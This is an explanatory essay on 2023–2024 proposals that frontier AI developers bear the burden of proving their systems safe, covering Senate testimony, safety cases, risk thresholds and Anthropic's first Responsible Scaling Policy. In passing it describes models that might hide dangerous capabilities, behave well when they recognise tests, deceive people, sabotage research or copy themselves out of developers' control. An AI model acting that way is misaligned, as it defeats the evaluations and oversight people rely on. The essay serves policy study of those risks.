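# Scientific and expert calls to shift the burden of proof onto frontier AI developers, 2023–2024

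## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on an AI developer?

In 2023 and 2024, prominent computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton argued that companies building the most powerful AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe enough before going ahead with them. At the time, a company could usually train and release a model unless somebody, typically an outside tester or a government, produced evidence that it was dangerous. The researchers described the change they wanted as shifting the burden of proof onto developers.

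These calls concerned "frontier AI", meaning the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. They also noted that the British government had changed its definition from "today's most advanced models" to "the most advanced models". Under the new wording, the frontier moves as models improve, so a system that counted in 2024 may not count two years later.

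### What a burden of proof does

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts, where it long had two meanings. The US Supreme Court distinguished them in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). A burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. A burden of persuasion means that the party with the burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

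One of the claims in that case shows how the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Michael Santoro injured his back and neck at work, developed nerve cancer within months and died, and his widow claimed compensation. The administrative judge found the evidence on the two sides equally convincing and awarded her the money, because the Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule that gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court held that federal law put the burden on the person seeking the award, so she lost on the same evidence.

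A burden of proof also has a weight, which lawyers usually call the standard of proof. Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, suggested picturing a zone in which the facts are too uncertain for a decision. The weight of the burden determines how wide the zone is, and the party that bears the burden loses any case that falls inside it. In most civil cases the zone is little more than an exact tie. In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so it can lose even when the evidence leans quite clearly against the defendant.

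The available evidence often leaves it unclear whether a frontier AI system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments must either act on thin evidence or wait and perhaps leave people exposed to serious harm. A burden of proof determines what happens until better evidence arrives, though it doesn't supply that evidence.

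"Proof" is a stronger word than most people in this debate intend. In the comments under *Reframing the burden of proof*, an April 2023 blog post by the researcher Akash Wasil, one reader preferred "burden of evidence" because they had first taken the title to mean that companies must prove safety conclusively. The original term remained in use, and researchers who used it generally meant that the developer bears both legal burdens. The developer must supply the evidence, and must hold back if the evidence is not good enough.

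### The working vocabulary

Much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something hazardous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have or show. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives as examples unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. The evidence a company needs depends on whether the red line is a capability or a behaviour. To show that its model cannot copy itself, a company needs tests of ability. If the model can copy itself and the company must show that it will not, the company needs evidence of how the model acts when nobody is testing it, which is much harder to get.

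An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, under which extra safeguards apply once a model can do certain things. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still report "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and add that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit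 poorly with established risk management.

Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries followed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break it into four components and sketch what each might hold for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account:

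- Scope: the system, its safeguards, who has access, and how much later improvement the argument allows for.
- Objective: a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more.
- Argument: the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried.
- Evidence: evaluation results, reports from outside testers who attacked the system, expert advice on where the red lines lie, and forecasts of how far later enhancements could raise its capabilities.

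This example is only an illustration, not a claim that such a case would be sound. A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces the reader otherwise. Anyone who asks a developer for a safety case is therefore already placing the burden of proof on the developer.

### Five things a demand has to fix

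A demand that companies prove their models are safe cannot be enforced until it specifies who must show safety, what they must show, to what standard, to whom, and before which step.

The burden would fall on the developer, a term Buhl and colleagues use for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems. This leaves out the many firms that build products on top of those systems. The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can also fall on different parties. A law might require a company to run tests and publish the results, but still require the government to establish danger before it could block a release. The company would then carry the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, and could go ahead with the release in a doubtful case.

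A company could be required to show that its model crosses no red line, that the risk stays below a numerical limit, or merely that it followed its own rules. These standards are very different, since a company can keep every promise in its own safety policy and still release something dangerous if the policy was poor. Buhl and colleagues therefore insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that reporting that the company tested the system with the best available techniques is not enough.

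The *standard* of proof is easy to confuse with the risk threshold. Two regulators could both require risk below 1% but apply different standards. One might accept a developer's best estimate of 0.9%. The other might require 95% confidence that the true risk is below 1%, which could be vastly harder to show for a poorly understood system.

It matters whom the developer has to convince, because someone must be able to reject its case. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator acts on it. A board has more commercial reasons than a regulator to accept the case, but a regulator knows much less about the system than the developer does. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, gives this gap in knowledge as one reason to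 require approval, since a developer that needs permission has to disclose what it knows.

Casual statements of the demand are most often vague about which step the proof must come before. A developer trains a model, usually puts it to work inside the company, and only later releases it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before release comes too late for several dangers, because by then staff could have misused the model, or the model could have sabotaged research or copied itself out of the company's control. METR adds that some of these risks could arise during training. But if the proof were required before training, there would be no finished model to test, so the developer would have to argue from forecasts and from the behaviour of smaller models.

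US drug approval is a familiar system that specifies all five. A company must test its drug and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency's reviewers study the company's data and do not test the drug themselves. The company has to show that the drug works and is safe for its intended use. The agency weighs benefits against risks, so it may approve a drug for a fatal disease despite side effects that would rule out a drug for a milder one. Inconclusive evidence counts against the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), the FDA may refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is "insufficient information" to tell.

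### A clean test under two rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. The developer runs the test and it finds nothing. How likely is it that the model is still dangerous?

Picture 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 are dangerous; the test catches 160 and misses 40. All 800 safe models pass. So 840 models come through with a clean result, and 40 of them are dangerous:

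$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.80 \times 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.84} \approx 4.8\%$$

The test was worth running because it lowered the chance of danger from 20% to just under 5%. But whether the developer can release the model depends entirely on the rule. If a model counts as safe unless someone has shown it to be dangerous, the developer can release it, because nobody has shown that. If the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%, it has not done so and must withhold the model.

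Applied to all 840 models with clean results, the stricter rule holds back 800 harmless models along with the 40 dangerous ones. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm the 40 would do and how much good the 800 would do. People who disagree about the burden of proof often really disagree about these harms and benefits.

To get under 1%, the developer could find a test that catches about 96% of dangerous models. Or it could run a second test as good as the first, which would bring the figure to 0.008/0.808, just under 1%, provided that the two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. That condition is hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that models have more commonly become able to tell tests from real use. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both, and the second clean result would then add very little evidence of safety.

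The choice of rule only matters in the middle. Had the test found something, the model would have failed under both rules. Had the chance of danger been 2% to begin with, a clean result would have left 0.4%, and the model would have passed under both. So a great deal rides on the starting figure, and for a real frontier model there is no agreed one. A developer who starts from 2% and a critic who starts from 20% can accept exactly the same test result and still disagree about whether the developer has done its duty. (Nor is a 4.8% chance that a model is dangerous the same as a 4.8% chance of catastrophe: someone may still have to misuse the model, and other safeguards may still have to fail.)

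### The main texts of 2023 and 2024

- April 2023: Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, asked that developers supply evidence of safety, so that auditors would not have to find evidence of danger.
- October 2023: Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, posted the preprint of what became their paper in the journal *Science*.
- Autumn 2023: the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, asked developers to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross red lines, in a statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.
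- March 2024: the second dialogue, in Beijing, proposed a list of such lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*.
- March 2024: *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, set out the kinds of argument a developer could make.
- May 2024: *Science* published the paper by Bengio and colleagues, with the sentence that developers "should carry the burden of proof".
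- June 2024: Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, used that name for the principle that developers must present positive evidence of risks below set limits, as nuclear operators do.
- September 2024: the third dialogue, in Venice, called AI safety a "global public good".
- October 2024: Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases in actual decisions.

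## Who first asked developers to show safety in 2023, and on what grounds?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had gathered 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories included Bengio; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI methods. All three testified about AI before the US Senate that year.

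The signatories also set a condition that would outlast the pause. Labs should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, and systems with greater potential effects should require stronger grounds for confidence. This put the burden of proof on developers before development even began, though the signatories didn't use that term. The condition also required more than safety, since a harmless system with no clear benefit would fail. But the signatories didn't say who "we" were. The closest they came was to propose that labs and outside experts use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety protocols, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

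A footnote in the letter cites the OECD's AI principles as a legal precedent for the phrase "reasonable doubt". Under those principles, however, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which concerns the size of the danger rather than the strength of the evidence. The letter therefore left both the standard of proof and the acceptable level of risk unsettled.

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made a more definite proposal to governments. General-purpose and other high-risk systems would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before deployment, and the auditor would grant it only "if the developer of the system can demonstrate" that it had taken appropriate measures against risk. This was a weaker demand than the letter's, because a developer can take every appropriate measure and still have a dangerous system.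 The proposal also allowed leftover risks "deemed tolerable" if the developer disclosed them and followed set procedures for limiting harm.

In February 2023, slightly before the letter, Marcus and the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner had asked governments to pause large-scale deployment while research continued, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* Microsoft had just released a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a reporter, and similar incidents had come up months before the launch. They pointed to new medicines, which start with small trials and reach more people only once regulators have seen enough evidence of safety, and wanted authorities to judge major AI releases in a similar way.

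### Wasil's three arguments

The letter and the essay asked for evidence of safety as part of a case for slowing down. In April 2023, Akash Wasil made the burden of proof itself the subject, in the blog post that also appeared as *Shifting the burden of proof*. He was responding to people who worked on evaluations and were, he thought, settling for too little. Some of them had told him that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, couldn't find anything wrong with it. Wasil gave three reasons for reversing that rule, which can be set out as premises and conclusions:

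1. A dangerous model could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, while holding back a safe model delays its benefits by years or decades. When the possible loss is so much greater than the possible gain, caution is right. So developers should not deploy a model whose safety is in doubt.
2. Nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will emerge, or whether tests will be good enough by then to detect them, and a model might hide them. So a clean test result does not show that a model is safe, and should not be enough for deployment.
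3. Developers have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than outside auditors. The duty to produce evidence should fall on whoever is best able to produce it. So it should fall on developers.

The first argument can be put as arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing a model causes a catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it does, and $B$ the benefit of releasing it now if it doesn't. Holding the model back is the better choice when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, which means when

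$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 times the benefit of release, the developer should wait whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. In the earlier example, a model with a clean test result still had a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. If one in twenty dangerous models caused a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.24%, and the developer should wait. But by the same reasoning, someone who put the risk from GPT-4 at one in a million would release it. The argument is strong for models that might plausibly be catastrophic and weak for the rest, so applying it requires a way to tell them apart before anyone knows whether they are safe.

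The second argument also weakens the case for asking developers to show safety, because tests too poor for an auditor to rely on are too poor for a developer as well. Wasil saw this, and suggested that a developer might instead show that it fully or almost fully understood how its model makes decisions. He admitted that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would be enough, and wanted companies to err on the side of caution until they could supply it. He also accepted that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, as several people he respected believed, but he thought it reckless to bet on that.

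Wasil's third argument justifies giving developers the burden of production, meaning the duty to supply evidence, because they can run tests that outsiders can't. But it doesn't justify ruling against them when the results are inconclusive, which depends on his first two arguments. Developers also have the most to gain from a favourable finding, which is presumably why Wasil wanted a government body, or one approved by government, to review the evidence. He did not claim that such a system was more likely than not to come about.

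### Drugs or aeroplanes?

Wasil used the FDA as his model, and commenters disagreed about whether this was wise. One agreed with his conclusion but thought the FDA had often been too strict, keeping safe and effective medicines from patients. This commenter suggested using aviation instead, because its regulators were competent and respected and the comparison would win AI safety more supporters.

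Another reader thought the FDA was a fairer comparison, because a drug regulator can do serious harm by being too strict or too lenient. Critics faulted the agency for approving a Covid vaccine later than Britain did, and also for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily. An aviation regulator that asks for too much safety mostly makes flying more expensive, and few people complain. This reader expected AI regulators, like the FDA, to be attacked both for holding back useful models and for letting bad ones through, and to face similar pressure from companies. A refusal costs a single drug company a fortune, whereas airlines all face the same safety costs and can pass them on to passengers.

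The dispute was mostly about reputation. When someone asked how the two systems differ, the reader who favoured aviation admitted they were repeating what others had said. Still, the choice of comparison affects the sum above. People thinking of aviation treat $B$, the benefit lost by waiting, as small, while those thinking of medicine expect it to be large at least some of the time.

Other readers worried about what the evidence would look like. The one who preferred "burden of evidence" to "burden of proof" imagined a company reporting that it had spent a certain amount trying to break its model and found no problems. The developer would then be doing the work, but a failed search for danger would still be taken to show safety. Another reader passed on a warning that catching a deceptive model may be harder than training one that doesn't deceive. If regulators settled on a poor test and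 passing it came to mean "safe", labs would have little reason to do the harder work. Someone else feared that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones deploy first. One commenter thought that the demand, read literally, banned AI development altogether.

### What the Senate heard

On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. When a senator asked for specific rules, Marcus first proposed a review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing. He later said that to get a licence, a company would have to "make a safety case" arguing that its product would do more good than harm, and qualified outside scientists would decide whether it had done enough. He gave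 the example of AutoGPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and source code with little supervision. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released a program like that.

In June, Marcus (2023) added in *Replies to Senate Queries* that the outside experts could ask for more data and further safeguards, while small research deployments would need little more than registration. So the duty depended on how many people a system would reach. At the hearing he had spoken of products introduced to "a hundred million people". This fit his concerns, which were false information, bad medical advice, political manipulation and companies whose plan amounted to "trust us". He thought human-level AI might be 50 years away, and his case didn't depend on it. The drawback is that a company using a very capable model only internally would never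 have to make a safety case.

Altman also proposed an agency that would license work above some level of capability, set tests that a model must pass before deployment, and require independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. But he argued against waiting too long to release systems, telling the senators that OpenAI released imperfect ones early because people learn what a technology can do, and what rules it needs, by using it. He said that building something very powerful in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. He had a point, since some evidence about safety comes only from use. The drug trials that Marcus had in mind are one way to get such evidence while exposing few people.

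Montgomery wanted less regulation than either of them. IBM favoured rules for particular high-risk uses, under which companies would assess the impact of their systems and publish the results. She saw no need for a new agency.

The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By then, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, called these "unspecific and unenforceable", and listed licensing and independent testing among the rules he thought both parties could support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Amodei asked for testing and auditing of new and more powerful models. He worried most about biological weapons. Some of the steps in making them can't be found in textbooks, and Anthropic and outside specialists had found that AI tools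 could already fill in some of these, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that the tools would fill in all of them within two or three years.

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, stated the burden of proof more plainly than any other witness at either hearing. He told the senators that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must all meet set safety criteria before anyone may sell or deploy them. "It is for the provider to show that their systems meet these criteria," he said, and "so be it" if a provider can't.

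He conceded that nobody could write down a criterion that would rule out only the systems that threaten human existence, and that there was no accepted safe design for AI, as there is for nuclear reactors. He compared the existing methods for making models safer to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He therefore proposed basic requirements that were necessary but not sufficient. Under these, systems must not copy themselves, break into other computers, help people make biological or chemical weapons, or defame real people. Providers must also build in a way to shut down a system and every copy of it, and show that the shutdown works.

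The penalty Russell proposed for unacceptable behaviour was removal from the market, possibly with a fine. This penalty applies only after release, once somebody has caught the system misbehaving, so it returns to outsiders part of the burden of proof that his principle had shifted to developers. He expected the threat to push companies into research on making their systems predictable, and perhaps it would. More radically, he proposed building the burden of proof into computer chips. Computers today run any program that isn't known to be malicious. Russell wanted machines that run only programs known to be safe, ideally because each program carries a proof of its safety that the hardware can check. He admitted that the switch would take a huge effort, and nobody knew how to write such a proof for large neural networks.

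In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed banning powerful AI systems that are "not convincingly safe". He also told senators that no advanced system at the time was demonstrably safe against the risk that humans would lose control of it. By his account, the ban would have applied to any existing system that was powerful enough to be covered.

Bengio's reasoning differed a little from Wasil's. He argued that giving an AI system a goal is like writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. People usually close such loopholes after someone has used them. With a superhuman system, each loophole might lead to irreparable harm before anyone closed it, and there might be only a few chances to get it right. This is a reason to want evidence beforehand even from an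 honest and careful developer. Marcus relied much more on distrust of the companies.

### The same demand from present harms

Two weeks after the July hearing, three American advocacy groups took a similar position on different grounds. In *Zero Trust AI Governance*, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2023) argued that companies should have to prove, at every stage of a system's life, that it is not harmful. They were concerned about harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination and surveillance, and about the technology industry's poor record of policing itself. They also wanted governments to enforce existing laws vigorously and ban some uses outright.

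Evidence is easier to get for present harms than for catastrophic ones. A company can test whether a hiring tool treats women worse than men, but has no comparable way to measure how often its model would cause a catastrophe. However, weighing harm against benefit gives a weaker case for demanding proof about present harms. If the harm $L$ is about as large as the benefit $B$, then $B/(B+L)$ is a half, and holding a system back makes sense only if it is more likely than not to do harm. Demanding proof in such cases needs another justification, probably that the company gets the benefit while someone else suffers the harm.

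That autumn, the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, tried to join the two lines of argument in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter to members of Congress. They asked for a federal licensing body that would authorise an advanced system only if the developer could demonstrate that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The list is long, and fairness alone has several competing definitions. They chose the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as a model for the new body, which was odd because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency doesn't approve them before sale.

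### Shifting the burden or only asking for tests

A testing requirement and a shift in the burden of proof can look much alike on paper, but they differ when a developer has run the tests and the results don't settle whether the system is safe.

| Proposal | What the developer must show or do | Before which step | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | Positive effects and manageable risks | Development | Developer waits |
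| Future of Life Institute, certification | Appropriate measures against risk | Deployment | Developer waits |
| Future of Life Institute, computing power | Complete a risk assessment | Large training runs | Developer may go ahead |
| Wasil | Evidence that the model is safe | Deployment | Developer waits |
| Marcus | Benefits outweigh harms | Large-scale deployment | Developer waits |
| Altman | Pass set tests | Deployment | Depends on the tests |
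| Montgomery | Publish an impact assessment | High-risk uses | Developer may go ahead |
| Russell | Set safety criteria met | Deployment or sale | Developer waits |
| Bengio | Convincing safety | Any use of powerful systems | Developer waits |
| *Zero Trust AI Governance* | System is not harmful | Every stage | Developer waits |
| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | Safety, fairness and net benefit | Deployment | Developer waits |

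In the same April paper as the certificate, the Future of Life Institute proposed that governments prevent reckless training by making access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on "the completion of a comprehensive risk assessment", including a plan for reducing the risks. A company whose assessment found high or unknown risks could still get the computing power. The institute's demand was therefore much stricter at deployment than before training, the reverse of what its open letter had implied.

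It is less clear whether Altman's proposal put the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to pass a set of tests before releasing a model, but a model that passed them all could be released even if it had a danger nobody had thought to test for. The agency would write the tests, so it would have to foresee every serious danger. Marcus's reviewers could refuse a licence because the company had failed to address a risk, whether or not a test for it existed.

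The fullest regulatory proposal of that summer was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its concerns were that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models spread quickly after release. It proposed safety standards under which developers would assess risks before deployment, let outside experts examine the model, use the findings to decide whether and how to deploy it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Developers would have to produce evidence and act sensibly on it, but they would still make the decision. The paper also raised the possibility of licences. If developers had to satisfy a regulator to get a licence before deploying a frontier model, the burden of proof would shift to them. If the regulator could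 only punish breaches of the standards afterwards, the government would have to prove the breach.

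## Did companies' scaling policies put the burden on the wrong side?

Congress did not act on the licensing proposals it heard in the summer of 2023. On 19 September, Anthropic (2023) put into effect its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself on when to stop training a model or hold back its release. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power or better methods. A week later ARC Evals, the testing group that had advised Anthropic, published a general version for other developers to adapt, which now appears under METR's name as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

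Critics soon objected that such policies let a company continue developing its models until somebody found a danger, an arrangement Wasil had attacked in April. How far they were right depends on the steps the policies set out.

### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its latest model, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

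The procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. While training a model, Anthropic would test it for ASL-3 abilities every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.)
2. If the tests raised no alarm, training would continue.
3. If they did raise an alarm and Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security measures ready, it would switch them on and continue.
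4. If the measures weren't ready, it would pause training and look more closely. If the tests turned out to be too sensitive, it would write new ones, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
5. If the model had already passed into ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.
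6. Before anyone used an ASL-3 model, inside the company or outside, leading experts would try to get catastrophically dangerous help from it. Anthropic would deploy it only if they failed.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. If danger begins at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at just under 10 units, finds nothing, and doesn't test again until just under 40. The second test still catches the model about 20 units before danger begins. But this works only if the tests can detect the dangerous ability at 10 units, and Anthropic conceded that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

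Anthropic's sample tests for self-copying were also cautious, because a model did not have to succeed reliably to pass them. Each of the five tasks would take a human expert between two and eight hours. One was to write a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that would install a working language-model agent on every poorly protected computer in a small network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would pass a given task with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

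METR asked other developers to state in their own policies which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections would be needed, how they would test models, how they would respond if a model went past the limits, and how outsiders could check all this. Before building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer would need security good enough to prevent its theft. It would also need reliable restrictions on the model's use before deploying it. For a model that might cause human extinction, the developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

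An exception might also let a developer continue scaling if it thought its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Anthropic's own exception was narrower. It covered extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments.

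### The charge that these policies presumed safety

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil advised governments against relying on companies' responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Both worked at Control AI, a group campaigning against the development of superhuman AI. "The RSP system presumes that Frontier AI is safe until proven otherwise," they wrote in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). They argued that companies could keep scaling until auditors had clear evidence that a model was already dangerous, and that this would be too late because extinction was at stake.

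The charge fits the second step of Anthropic's procedure, where a clean result allowed training to continue without anyone having to argue that the model was safe. Anthropic would have continued training in the earlier invented example, even though a clean result still left a 4.8% chance of danger. Miotti and Wasil were less accurate about the auditors. Anthropic ran the tests itself, so it already carried the burden of production, but it didn't carry the burden of persuasion, because no outsider had to accept that a clean result was good enough.

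They had four further objections:

- The policies were voluntary, each company judged its own compliance, and the exception for reckless competitors let it decide who counted as reckless.
- For the more capable systems at ASL-4 and above, the safeguards did not exist, as Anthropic itself admitted.
- Companies did not have to say what they would do on finding a dangerous model.
- The tests could work only with an exhaustive list of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, and nobody had one.

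The complaint that companies did not have to say what they would do was wrong about Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, which included pausing and locking down the model's weights. METR had also made a planned response one of the five matters it said a policy should cover. The complaint was fairer about ASL-4, because Anthropic had promised only to write the definition and the tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and its own board would approve them. The objection about enforcement was stronger, because Anthropic's board could change any of the rules after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider could stop it.

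### A ban, and a demand for evidence below it

Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to sort AI development by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a proposed international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train a model above $10^{24}$ operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. A lower figure, which they left open, would mark the "danger threshold". Between the two thresholds, a company could go ahead only if it gave regulators "affirmative evidence" that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, MAGIC would not regulate AI development.

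The company would need this evidence before developing a system and again before releasing it, and government inspectors would check the results. Miotti and Wasil offered some examples of what a company might have to show:

- It understands how its model reaches conclusions.
- It can keep the model from using a particular fact or set of facts.
- It can prevent the model from ever producing certain content.
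- It is aware of every fact the model knows.
- It has a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative.
- Getting around the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than some set amount, such as $100,000.

They thought governments should at least insist on evidence against deception. Some of the examples would be less useful than others. A company might know every fact in its model and still have little idea what the model would do with them, and many governments and criminal groups could find $100,000. Most of the criteria also require a finished model, so it is hard to see how a company could meet them before development.

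Miotti and Wasil presented the list as illustrative and admitted that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety." They called this concerning and said companies might have to explore new approaches. Until someone found a way to show affirmative safety, their middle tier would have worked as a second ban. They would probably have accepted that, since they wanted to end the race between companies.

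Miotti and Wasil wrote that the burden of proof should fall on companies doing frontier research. But with the compute cap at about the size of ChatGPT, companies would have had to provide evidence only for smaller models, and no evidence would have allowed them to build larger ones. MAGIC could have built more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that this was safe. Because MAGIC would also have set the thresholds and enforced the cap, world leaders would have been the main check on its evidence.

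They looked to nuclear power for a numerical limit, but they described the American rule in two ways. In one, the limit was a 0.1% increase in cancer rates among people living near a reactor; in the other, it was a 0.1% chance of any increase. A reactor certain to raise cancer rates by 0.05% would meet the first limit but not the second. An AI regulator would need to choose between these kinds of limit before a company could try to meet one.

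*Taking control* contains an early use of "affirmative safety" in a paper on AI, eight months before Wasil, Clymer and colleagues used the term as their title. The policy that Miotti and Wasil were attacking already included the idea. Anthropic had written in September that its higher levels might require research breakthroughs to give "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which was "generally not possible today". It expected to need an "affirmative case" at ASL-4 that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Both sides therefore agreed that very capable systems would call for this kind of evidence and that nobody could yet supply it, but Miotti and Wasil wanted to require it at once, while Anthropic wanted to wait until its models were more capable.

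### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, made a different complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted on 25 October as simeon_c (2023). He compared the new policies with ordinary practice in dangerous industries, where an organisation first decides what likelihood and severity of risk are acceptable. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until all of them are within the limit, and it has failed if it can't tell whether a risk is within the limit.

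The scaling policies started from capabilities and did not specify how much risk was acceptable. ARC Evals gave the example of a model that would let most people with a life-sciences degree do as well as PhD specialists at developing a bioweapon. Campos asked why the threshold should be "most" of them and whether 10% would be fine, which could not be answered without a limit on the risk itself. Anthropic also wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic could show it was below one in a thousand.

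Campos had informally polled some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew on how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Their answers were several times above 1% and went up to 5%. Other experts would have given far lower figures, but Anthropic had published no estimate to compare with these. Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate such risks. The panel would estimate, for instance, how likely China or Russia was to steal such a model each year, and would publish its method. Koessler and colleagues would have thought such estimates too unreliable to settle the matter.

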